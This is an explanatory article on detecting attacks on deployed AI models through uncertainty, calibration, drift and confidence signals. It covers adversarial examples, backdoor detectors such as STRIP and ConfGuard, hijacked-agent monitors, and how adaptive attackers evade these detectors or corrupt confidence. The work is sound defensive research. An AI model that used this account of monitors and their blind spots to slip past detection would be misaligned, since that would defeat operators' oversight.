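# Uncertainty, confidence, behavioural drift and explanation stability as signs of attack on a deployed AI model

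## What does a runtime monitor measure, and when can its alarm be trusted?

A runtime monitor is a program that watches an AI model in use and raises an alarm when a measured signal crosses a threshold. Operators use monitors to catch both ordinary breakdowns and attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make a model err, corrupt what it learns, turn it against its user or copy it. The surest way to tell that a model has gone wrong is to compare its outputs with the right answers, called labels, but in use these often come late or not at all. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and articles, reports that operators usually watch instead for drift, a change over time in the distribution of the model's inputs or outputs, and use it to estimate how well the model is still doing. Uncertainty, confidence and the stability of a model's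 explanations can be used in the same way.

### What an operator can see

Radar, the payments company Stripe's fraud filter, is a good example of the data a monitor can use. When a shopper clicks "purchase", Radar examines more than 1,000 characteristics of the payment and uses a neural network to estimate the fraud risk. This takes less than 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account from about 2023. The merchant sees a score from 0 to 99. By default, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 65 or more means elevated risk, and Radar blocks payments that score 75 or more as high risk. Radar logs the risk level and the action taken for each payment. If the evaluation fails, the entry reads "unknown", and in Stripe's sample record the payment still goes through.

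Stripe's engineers can see more than the merchant can. They have a table of the features that did most to raise or lower a given score. This is a form of feature attribution, which assigns each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Because they run the network themselves, they could also record its internal states, the numbers that the hidden layers compute between input and score.

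Nobody can tell at that moment whether the payment was fraudulent. Cardholders typically have 120 days to dispute a charge, and a dispute can take another two to three months to settle, according to Stripe's *How disputes work*. For a holiday or a concert ticket, the 120 days generally start on the date of the event. A final label can therefore arrive seven months or more after the payment. A blocked payment never gets a label, because there is no charge to dispute. Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure its models' performance, including false positives.

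*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) groups monitors for vehicle and robot vision by whether they check the network's inputs, internal states or outputs. Input monitors detect obvious anomalies well but subtle ones poorly. A monitor of internal states might store the range of values that each hidden neuron took during training, then raise an alarm when a new input drives a neuron outside its range. This gives more insight into causes but often requires a lot of computation. Output monitors are simple to add because they need only the model's answers and probabilities, but networks tend to give highly confident wrong answers in unfamiliar situations. The survey found no single monitor that covers every risk.

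### The attacks, and what each might disturb

Using a stolen card is an attack on Radar only when the thief shapes the payment so that Radar scores it wrongly, or tampers with what Radar learns. A monitor for attacks has to detect these cases, which are presumably rarer than fraud.

An adversarial example is an input slightly altered to make the model give a wrong answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites black and white stickers on a road sign that fooled a vision system. Such an input might make the model less certain, or make its answer depend on odd parts of the image, so output probabilities, internal states and attributions are worth monitoring. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what the model learns. It happens before the model is deployed, and the most likely sign is a difference between the model before and after a round of training.

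A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In NIST's taxonomy, it is the only attack that requires control of both the training data and the inputs to the deployed model. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so a monitor of its outputs has little to detect. When the trigger is present, attributions might concentrate on it.

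Language models face two further attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model break its safety rules. It might show in the wording of the prompt or in the probabilities of the words in the reply. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to redirect it. This is mainly a worry for agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) points out that a hijacked agent has to pursue the attacker's goal through its tools, so the log of tool calls is a natural place to look for signs of an attack.

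An attacker can send a long series of probing queries through the model's ordinary interface and use the returned labels or confidences to find the model's weak spots or copy it. The series may look odd even if each query looks normal.

### One input, a window of inputs, or the model itself

A monitor can score a single input as it arrives. This works well for detecting adversarial examples, jailbreaks and backdoor triggers, and it gives the operator a chance to stop the request before it causes harm. The score is noisy because it is based on only one input.

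A monitor can instead examine a window of activity, such as the last hour's traffic, one customer's last thousand requests, or all the tool calls in one agent session. This helps detect card testing, in which a thief runs many stolen card numbers to find out which still work. Each payment may look like a normal purchase, even though the burst does not. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* says that card testing calls for different models and signals from other stolen-card fraud. Stripe's engineers once gave Radar a yes-or-no feature for whether a business was under a distributed fraud attack. It helped less than they had expected, because the network was already detecting the pattern from its other inputs. A window can also hide an isolated attack, because one adversarial image among 10,000 ordinary ones barely moves an average.

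The remaining option is to test the model itself after retraining or a supplier's update. The operator can run a fixed set of inputs through the old and new versions and compare their predictions, confidence and attributions. This is the natural check for poisoning, but it can miss a backdoor, because test inputs without the trigger don't activate the hidden behaviour.

The choice of unit also changes how many false alarms a given error rate produces. A monitor that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless requests raises about 1,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million requests a day. If the monitor scores hourly windows instead, the same error rate produces about one false alarm every six weeks.

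### From a score to an alarm

Most monitors compute a number for each case and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. For a classifier, the simplest number is confidence, the probability the model gives to its chosen output. A monitor might raise an alarm whenever confidence falls below 0.6. The meaning of 0.6 depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with confidence 0.6, 60% of them are correct. By contrast, Stripe presents Radar's score as a level of risk, so a score of 75 need not mean that 75 in 100 such payments are fraudulent.

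To measure calibration, engineers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. The result is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, the detector AIDE-PROGAN had an error of 0.12 to 0.13 with anywhere from 5 to 50 bins. The error describes only the data used to measure it, and those data seldom include attacks. A model can be almost perfectly calibrated on last month's traffic and still be wrong, at 0.99 confidence, on every input an attacker sends.

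Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. A looser threshold raises both. Neither rate is enough to judge a detector on its own. For example, Stripe announced in 2025 that a new model had raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. That is a gain in true positives, but it doesn't show how many legitimate payments the model also flags.

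AUROC measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

### Why most alarms can be false

The person who receives an alarm wants to know whether this one is real. The relevant number is precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, and it depends on how common attacks are:

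precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of all cases that are attacks, T is the true-positive rate and F is the false-positive rate. The term pT is the share of all cases that are attacks and set off the alarm, and (1 − p)F is the share that are harmless but set it off.

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack, and that a monitor flags 95% of attacks (T) and 1% of harmless inputs (F). Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless inputs. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, a precision of about 8.7%. The table gives the precision of the same monitor at other attack rates, and of a monitor with a tenth of the false positives.

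| Share of attacks | Precision at F = 1% | Precision at F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 91.3% | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 90.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 48.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.7% |

Catching more attacks barely improves precision. If the monitor caught all of them, precision at one attack in 1,000 would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate F to 0.1% instead would raise it to 48.7%. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is also the limiting factor for systems that watch computers for break-ins.

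Around 2023, Stripe put fraud at roughly one payment in 1,000 and said that its fraud detector, Radar, wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments. Even if Radar had caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would have been legitimate. Stripe's newer figure is that Radar wrongly blocks fewer than 0.05% of legitimate payments. At the same fraud rate, and again assuming Radar caught every fraud, about a third of blocked payments, or slightly less, would be legitimate.

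AUROC does not reflect any of this because it does not depend on p. A detector gets the same AUROC whether attacks make up half the traffic or a millionth. AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that no operator could use in practice. Two detectors can therefore both have an AUROC of 0.8 but differ greatly in how reliable their alarms are. Suppose the first scores 60% of attacks above every harmless input but cannot distinguish the other attacks from harmless inputs. With a strict threshold, it catches 60% of attacks with no false alarms. The second scores every attack above 60% of harmless inputs but cannot distinguish attacks from the other 40%. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, at most about one in 400 of the second detector's alarms is real, whatever the threshold.

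When attacks are rare, a monitor's alarm is less likely to be correct. Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets in earlier evaluations of agent monitors. Their own simple statistical detector had an AUROC of 0.879 and, at its threshold, flagged 77.1% of hijacked sessions and 19.2% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, its precision is 0.004. The attack rate can also change which detector looks better. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, when 1% of images were synthetic, AIDE-PROGAN reached a precision of 0.57 and an ensemble of detectors only 0.13, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times higher.

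An operator seldom knows p, so it helps to calculate precision for a range of values of p. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, ask evaluators of defences against faked voice and video calls to state the base rate they assume and report how many legitimate calls pass undisturbed.

Even a detector that raises no false alarms in testing may raise mostly false alarms in use. One of the detectors Abbasi and colleagues tried, which reads the full text of each session, flagged none of 825 harmless sessions. With a sample of that size, its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.4%. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, only roughly 16% of the sessions it flagged would then be real attacks.

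### An unusual signal is not yet an attack

The false-positive rate is an average over harmless sessions, which vary a great deal. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble hijacked ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 0.117 if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 0.039 if they are all hard negatives. An operator whose customers use the model in unusual but harmless ways should expect precision closer to 0.039.

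Faults also disturb the signals. Naveed and colleagues list missing values, wrong formats, corrupted data and bugs in the software that feeds the model. They count both innocent new inputs and malicious ones among the data that fall outside what a model learned from. Sometimes the same reading could have an innocent or a hostile cause. Many cards used from one internet address may mean that a thief is testing stolen numbers, but Stripe notes that there may be legitimate reasons (a university network would be one), and Radar weighs that feature alongside all the others.

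An unusual reading is evidence of an attack only if it is more common in attacked sessions than in others. A monitor built from normal traffic alone measures how rare a reading is in normal sessions, but not how often attacks produce it. If a reading appears in one in 1,000 attacked sessions and one in 1,000 others, it is rare, but seeing it gives the operator no more reason to suspect an attack.

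An agent can also encounter many harmless new things at once. When Abbasi and colleagues masked every tool name, as if all the tools were new to the detector, its false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. A company that gives its agent a new set of tools could therefore see many false alarms.

A normal reading does not prove that an input is safe. Networks can be confidently wrong, and an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector, will design the attack to produce normal readings. NIST says defences should be tested against such attackers, because past defences have looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. A true-positive rate measured on attackers who didn't know about the monitor probably overstates how often it will detect one who does.

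## Is a model less certain when its input has been tampered with?

Adversarial examples tend to lie where a model ought to be less certain than usual. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class, separated by decision boundaries. An attacker who can change an image only slightly will often push it just over the nearest boundary, where the model's probabilities are close to even. The change may also move the image away from the training data. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel patterns, and the network had no training examples from the rest. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm when uncertainty rises above a threshold, without needing labels or knowledge of the attack.

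Some direct evidence indicates that attacked inputs lie near a model's decision boundaries. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor that measures how far an input can move before the model's answer changes. On two standard sets of small images, this distance was significantly smaller for adversarial examples than for correctly classified images.

An attacked image does not have to land where the model is uncertain. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, distinguished three cases. The image can end up far from real images of the wrong class, where a measure of distance from the training data should detect it. It can end up close to a boundary between classes, where uncertainty should detect it. Or it can end up in a "pocket", near real images of the wrong class but far from any boundary, where both measures may fail.

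### Putting a number on uncertainty

A classifier with C classes produces C raw scores, z₁ to z_C, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest measure is the maximum softmax probability, max_k p_k, which is the model's confidence. It takes no account of how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Predictive entropy does:

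H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln C for C classes, when every class is equally likely. The maximum is 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten.

A model can have high entropy for two quite different reasons. The input may be ambiguous: Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Or the model may have had no training data like it. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic, and only the second is a reason to suspect tampering. To separate them, a monitor needs predictions from several versions of the model. Write p⁽ᵗ⁾ for the probabilities from version t, and p̄ for their average over all T versions. Then:

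predictive entropy = H(p̄)

expected entropy = (1/T) Σ_t H(p⁽ᵗ⁾)

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p⁽ᵗ⁾)

Expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the individual versions. Subtracting it from the predictive entropy gives the mutual information, which reflects how much the versions disagree.

Two versions of a model that sorts photographs into cats and dogs might both give 50/50 for one photograph. The average is 50/50, so the predictive entropy is 0.693. Each version's own entropy is also 0.693, which leaves a mutual information of 0. For another photograph, one version might give 100/0 and the other 0/100. The average and the predictive entropy are the same as before, but each version's own entropy is 0, so the mutual information is 0.693. A monitor of predictive entropy would treat these photographs alike, while a monitor of mutual information would flag only the second.

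Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, because expected entropy can't be negative. If an attack makes every version of the model give the same wrong answer with near-certainty, all of these measures fall towards zero.

### Where the different versions come from

Monte Carlo dropout gets its versions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends, but for Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times, and treat each run as a separate version. This requires no extra training, but 50 runs can take 50 times as much computation as one. If only the last layers use dropout, only those layers have to run again.

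An ensemble is a set of networks, usually five or ten, that engineers train on the same data from different random starting points. Adding networks increases the variety but takes more computation to train. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) explains that dropout samples variations close to one trained solution, whereas the members of an ensemble can reach quite different solutions.

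A monitor can detect disagreement only if the versions of the model it compares are different enough to disagree. When they are too similar, the model can be confident about nonsense, as Smith and Gal showed. They compressed MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into a two-dimensional map, generated an image from each point, and measured a dropout network's uncertainty about it. The uncertainty estimates were sensible close to the training data, but further away there were "holes" where the network confidently classified essentially meaningless images, such as a blot it labelled a 2. A small ensemble of dropout networks filled in some of the holes, but Smith and Gal warn that it isn't guaranteed to find them all.

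### What the early experiments found

Feinman and colleagues ran one of the first large tests, using MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and used the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty score. (Smith and Gal later showed that this variance is roughly proportional to mutual information.) A second score, density, measured how close the image was, in the network's last hidden layer, to training images of the predicted class. For every attacked image, they also made a copy with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes, because a detector that flagged every slightly damaged image would be little use.

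The detector that combined both scores had an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. These figures probably overstate its performance a little, because Feinman and colleagues fitted the combination on examples of the same attacks they tested it on.

The researchers compared each attacked image with its original, using two versions of an attack that changes the image in many small steps. When the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, uncertainty rose for 83.4% of the CIFAR-10 images. When it continued well past that point, uncertainty rose for only 4.0%, so uncertainty alone would have been a misleading sign of attack. The density score fell for 98.8% of these more heavily altered images, which is presumably why the combined detector still had an AUROC of 0.954 on them.

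Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, traced the same effect by gradually increasing the strength of an attack on one image. Uncertainty rose until about the point where the label changed, then fell. Across the MNIST test images, the AUROC of a dropout-based score dropped from 0.93 for a moderate attack to 0.60 for a strong one. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.89 over the range of attack strengths they tried. An operator therefore can't assume that stronger attacks are always harder or always easier to detect.

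Smith and Gal moved from digits to full-size photographs of cats and dogs. They retrained the end of a large image classifier with dropout and ran each photograph through it 20 times. The harmless set again included noisy images. For an attack made in many small steps, predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.07, far worse than guessing, while mutual information had an AUROC of 0.73. They suggest that many of the ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the model and so had high entropy, while the model was more confident about the attacked ones.

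Speech recognition gave nearly the opposite result. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) added noise to recordings of spoken digits so that speech recognition systems transcribed them as digits of the attacker's choice. To build a detector without examples of attacks, they measured uncertainty on 1,000 harmless recordings, fitted a bell curve (Gaussian) to the scores, and flagged any new recording whose score was improbable under that curve. They tried an ordinary network, an ensemble of five, a dropout network and a Bayesian network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and draws several versions of the network from those ranges. Entropy worked well with all four, with an AUROC of 0.989 even for the ordinary network, which makes only a single prediction. Mutual information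 was excellent with the ensemble but no better than guessing with the dropout network.

| Test | Attack | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Gal: cats and dogs, dropout | many small steps | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Smith and Gal: cats and dogs, dropout | one large step | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Däubener and colleagues: speech, ensemble | many small steps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
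| Däubener and colleagues: speech, dropout | many small steps | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Däubener and colleagues: speech, Bayesian network | many small steps | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The best measure in one setting can therefore be useless in another. In theory, mutual information is the better measure because it should ignore inputs that are merely ambiguous, and one of Smith and Gal's experiments supports this. When they blended two digits into a realistic but ambiguous one, entropy rose and mutual information stayed roughly flat. When they overlaid the two images, producing something unlike any real digit, mutual information rose clearly too. But mutual information only helps if the versions of the model disagree when they should, and in the speech task they didn't. That task was also small, with a vocabulary of ten digits, so the high scores for entropy may not carry over to a full dictation system.

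A detector with a good AUROC can still have a low detection rate when the operator limits false alarms. As a rough guide, suppose the scores of attacked and harmless inputs follow bell curves of the same width, and the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.73 would then catch about 7% of attacks, one with 0.93 about 40%, and one with 0.99 about 83%. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, only about 4% of the alarms from the detector with an AUROC of 0.93 would be real.

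### When an attack makes the model more certain

The fall in uncertainty that these studies found follows from the attacker's goal. Smith and Gal point out that an attacker usually tries to lower the probability of the correct class or raise the probability of a chosen wrong one. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a successful attack tends to concentrate them on a single class, which lowers entropy.

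If a model with two classes gives a photograph of a cat a 90% probability of being a cat, the entropy of its prediction is 0.325. As an attack lowers that probability to 50%, entropy rises to its maximum of 0.693. If the attack continues until the probability is only 1%, entropy falls to 0.056, well below its original value. A monitor that flags high entropy would therefore detect the attack when the probability is near 50% but miss it at 1%.

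Schweighofer and colleagues tested both the assumption that attacks raise uncertainty and the assumption that they lower it. They trained ensembles of ten networks on four image datasets and attacked one member of each. They kept only images that the attacked network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. A single-step attack raised that network's entropy, while a stronger, multi-step attack lowered it. For the stronger attack, the network's own entropy was a much worse signal than measures that used the other members. The average prediction of all ten was slightly more uncertain than before, and disagreement between the members was the best signal. For the single-step attack, disagreement did worse than plain entropy.

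This supports using ensembles, but only to a limited extent. The attack targeted one network, so it's not surprising that it didn't fully fool the others. The researchers expected attacks on the average prediction to give similar results, because adversarial examples often fool several similar networks at once, but they didn't test this. The attackers also didn't try to keep the uncertainty score normal, as an adaptive attacker would.

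A monitor could flag low uncertainty instead, but its operator would have to know which kind of attack was coming. When Schweighofer and colleagues treated low uncertainty as the sign of the stronger attack, the attacked network's entropy went from one of the worst measures to the best. In Smith and Gal's test with cats and dogs, reversing the entropy score would turn an AUROC of 0.07 into 0.93. But the same reversal would give only 0.57 against their single-step attack, and about 0.01 for the ordinary network in the speech study.

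A monitor could also flag scores that are unusual in either direction, as the bell curve in the speech study does, but an image classifier should be very certain about easy images. A clear photograph of a cat may have an entropy close to zero, the lowest possible value. A finished attack that produces a confident wrong answer can therefore have the same score as the easiest ordinary photograph, and no threshold on that score will separate them.

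### Newer models, and the same disagreement

Recent work often replaces repeated runs with evidential networks, which estimate uncertainty in a single run. Such a network gives each class a positive number, α_k, representing the evidence for it. The probability of a class is its share of the total evidence, α₀, and a common measure of epistemic uncertainty is C / (α₀ + C), where C is the number of classes. With two classes, evidence of 1 and 1 gives probabilities of 50/50 and an uncertainty of 0.5. Evidence of 100 and 100 also gives 50/50, but the uncertainty is only about 0.01. The measure therefore distinguishes unfamiliar inputs, like the first, from ambiguous ones, like the second, which is also the purpose of mutual information.

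*AEGIS* (2026) uses an evidential classifier to protect vision sensors. The classifier's average entropy was 0.23 on clean images and higher under every kind of attack tried, including small pixel changes, printed-style patches and geometric distortions. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) also found that attacks raised uncertainty in a model that recognises landmines and unexploded ordnance. For one image, uncertainty rose from 0.222 when clean to 0.278, 0.434 and 0.555 as the researchers allowed larger changes.

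Both results fit the original hypothesis, but neither is a true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Attacked images can have higher uncertainty on average even if their scores overlap heavily with those of clean images. Some clean landmine images that the model classified correctly also had fairly high uncertainty, so a threshold low enough to catch the weakest attack might flag many of them.

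The strongest recent evidence suggests that a model can become more certain when its input has been tampered with. CLIP is a widely used model that classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", so it can handle classes it wasn't specifically trained on. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that attacks often made CLIP both less accurate and more certain. They saw this pattern on multiple datasets. On CIFAR-10, it occurred when each pixel changed by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. An uncertainty alarm on an unmodified CLIP might therefore miss the attacks and flag mainly difficult images that nobody has tampered with.

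Lu and colleagues then retrained CLIP's image component on attacked images. Earlier methods had mostly pulled each attacked image towards the correct description. Theirs also tried to preserve the image's similarity to the other descriptions and the total amount of evidence. After this training, uncertainty was higher on attacked images than on clean ones, as the hypothesis predicts. So developers can train a model to be less certain under attack, at least for attacks like those it was trained on. But an operator who buys a model from someone else has to test whether its uncertainty rises or falls under attack.

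Pooling many inputs can help detect weak signals, but the direction and size of the change still matter. *USAD* (2026) applies uncertainty tests to batches of queries. With batches of 50 and very small changes, one test detected 26% to 79% of attacked batches, depending on the attack.

### Why good calibration on clean data doesn't help

Even a well-calibrated model can be confidently wrong about attacked inputs, because calibration only means that confidence matches accuracy on average over ordinary data. An attacker searches for exceptions rather than drawing inputs from that data at random.

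Averaging calibration error over all traffic can also hide attacks. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on clean inputs, and one input in 1,000 is an attack that the model gets wrong with 0.99 confidence. Even if the operator later obtained every label, the expected calibration error would be only about 0.001 on all the traffic, compared with 0.99 on the attacked inputs alone.

Recalibrating the model doesn't solve this either. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on clean data. For a model with two classes, this changes the confidence values but not their order. Every threshold on the old scale has an equivalent on the new one that flags the same inputs, so the detector's AUROC doesn't change. With more classes the order can shift somewhat, but clean data still provides no information about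 how confident the model is on attacked inputs.

The classifier in *AEGIS* has an expected calibration error of just 1.8% on clean images, but this rises under every type of attack. Lu and colleagues improved CLIP's calibration under attack only by including attacked images in its training. That is useful, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration under new or stronger attacks.

### Too much certainty as a sign of a backdoor

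Abnormally high certainty can be a sign of a backdoor. The backdoor's trigger has to override everything else in the input, which makes the model's answer unusually hard to change.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector for tampered inputs to image classifiers. It makes many copies of each incoming image, overlays a different picture on each copy, and records the class the model predicts for it. With an ordinary image, the predictions vary because the overlays obscure its content. If the image contains a trigger that works on any background, most copies still show the trigger and get the attacker's chosen class. The detector flags an image when the entropy of its predicted classes is low. If the predictions for 100 copies of a normal road sign were spread evenly over ten classes, the entropy would be 2.303. If 98 copies of a triggered sign went to one class and two to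 another, it would be 0.098.

Low entropy is much more informative here than for a single prediction. A model may rightly be certain about a clear image of a stop sign, but it should become less certain when other pictures cover the sign. The method depends on the trigger surviving the overlays and working on any image. A trigger that works only on certain kinds of image would be harder to detect, and an ordinary image with one very prominent object might cause a false alarm.

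Language models offer a different version of the signal because they write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for each. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, found that models with a backdoor produce the attacker's planted text with abnormally high and steady confidence, a pattern they call "sequence lock". In normal writing, confidence may be high for several tokens but drops where the sentence could continue in more than one way, and planted text seldom has such points.

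The likely cause is repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of a training set of 10,000 examples and the developer goes through the set three times, the model trains on the planted reply 3,000 times and on each clean reply only three times. The model therefore memorises the planted text almost perfectly.

ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens whose probability is above 0.99 and resets to zero when one falls below. When the count exceeds ten, it stops the reply and reports a backdoor. The monitor adds almost no delay and needs only the probability of each chosen token, which many commercial services provide, so a customer could run it without access to the model itself.

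Wang and colleagues tested the detector on three open models with about seven or eight billion parameters, using three datasets and five kinds of trigger, from rare words to the style of the Bible or Shakespeare. In most cases it caught nearly 100% of the attacks with very few false positives. A simpler detector based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a whole text is to the model, caught 99.2% of attacks in one test but also flagged 97.5% of clean replies. Looking for an unbroken run of certainty evidently works better than averaging over the reply.

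The low false-positive rate may not hold for every use. The tests covered everyday questions and general chat, with replies of at most 50 tokens. A model that recites a well-known prayer, repeats a standard software licence or copies a passage from the user's document could also produce more than ten tokens in a row with very high confidence. Half of the test data contained triggers. Real triggers are presumably very rare, so even a very low false-positive rate could mean that most alarms are false.

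The signal also depends on the attacker planting a fixed piece of text. Wang and colleagues used targets whose exact wording matters, such as a command that downloads and runs a harmful program. A model with a backdoor that makes it write slightly insecure code, or favour one company in its recommendations, could use different words each time and might never produce a long run of near-certain tokens. Jailbreaks draw on what the model can already do rather than on planted text, so there is no particular reason to expect such a run from them either.

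## What happens when the attacker aims at the detector?

Feinman and colleagues tested dropout uncertainty against attacks designed to fool only the classifier. An adaptive attacker also tries to keep the monitored signal on the harmless side of the threshold.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, described three attackers who differ in what they know. The first doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows everything about the detector, including its internal parameters. The third knows what kind of detector is in use and how its developers trained it, but has no copy of it. Both the second and third attackers can adapt their attacks to the detector.

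Only a test against adaptive attackers can support a claim that a detector is secure. Suppose a shop flags every card purchase above $1,000, a rule that would have caught 90% of last year's thefts. Once thieves learn the rule, they spend $990 and it catches almost none of them. The 90% figure was correct for last year's thieves, but it didn't measure how easily a thief could avoid the rule. Detectors for AI models have the same problem, because the attacker usually chooses the attack after the operator has chosen the detector.

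Tests against unaware attackers are still worth running. Some real attackers won't know about the detector, and a detector that misses them will also miss attackers who are trying to evade it. These tests can therefore rule a detector out, but passing them isn't enough reason to trust it.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, including both of the scores that Feinman and colleagues had proposed. They first used a strong attack that ignored the detectors, then designed attacks against each one. Six did significantly worse than their inventors had believed even against the first attack, and none withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the detector.

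One of the ten detectors was a small neural network that took the outputs of an image classifier's hidden layers as input. It caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught only 81% and flagged 28% of harmless images. It failed completely when Carlini and Wagner designed an attack to evade it.

Dropout uncertainty held up best. It caught 96% of simple attacks on MNIST digits, with a false-positive rate below 1%. It caught 75% of the stronger attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 photographs. However, an attack designed to evade it succeeded 98% of the time.

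The detector did force the attacker to change the image more, because the change had to work whichever neurons dropout switched off. On MNIST, the average straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values had to grow from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to the point where people notice. On CIFAR-10, the change had to be about five times larger but was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only detector of the ten that they hadn't completely broken.

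Keeping the model secret added little protection. On MNIST, attacks prepared on a separate network trained on different data fooled the protected network 90% of the time. Making the changes to the images 15% larger raised the success rate to 98%.

The dropout detector still caught 60% of the attacks in the first attempt to evade it. If testing had stopped there, the detector might have seemed fairly robust. But the attack was weak, and a better one evaded the detector almost every time. A detector may survive an adaptive test only because the attack was poor, so how far the result can be trusted depends on the effort put into the attack.

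Carlini and Wagner also found detectors that worked for reasons unrelated to attacks. One looked for unusual statistical patterns in the pixels and did well on MNIST because the attacks happened to disturb the images' borders, which are almost always blank. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, it could not distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones. The density score of Feinman and colleagues also failed on CIFAR-10. For 80% of the images, the attacked copy looked more typical of its predicted class than the original did.

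They advised researchers to use strong attacks, try to evade the detector directly, test on more than MNIST, and report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Most of the papers they examined had not followed this advice.

### Attacks on the confidence itself

If people or other software use a model's uncertainty to decide what to check, an attacker can do damage by changing that uncertainty, without causing a wrong answer. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) defines two attacks of this kind by their goals. An overconfidence attack lowers the model's uncertainty, so that the operator trusts answers that need checking. An underconfidence attack raises it, so that the operator distrusts good answers or wastes time on them.

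A hospital might use a model to outline tumours on scans and have doctors recheck the outlines with high uncertainty. An overconfidence attack would keep a bad outline from being rechecked, while an underconfidence attack would make doctors recheck many scans that the model had outlined correctly. Similarly, a runtime monitor that flags high uncertainty would miss wrong answers under the first attack and raise many alarms about correct answers under the second.

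*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that an attacker can corrupt a model's uncertainty without changing any predicted label. This is possible because many systems use confidence mainly to rank their answers, keeping the most confident ones and abstaining on the rest.

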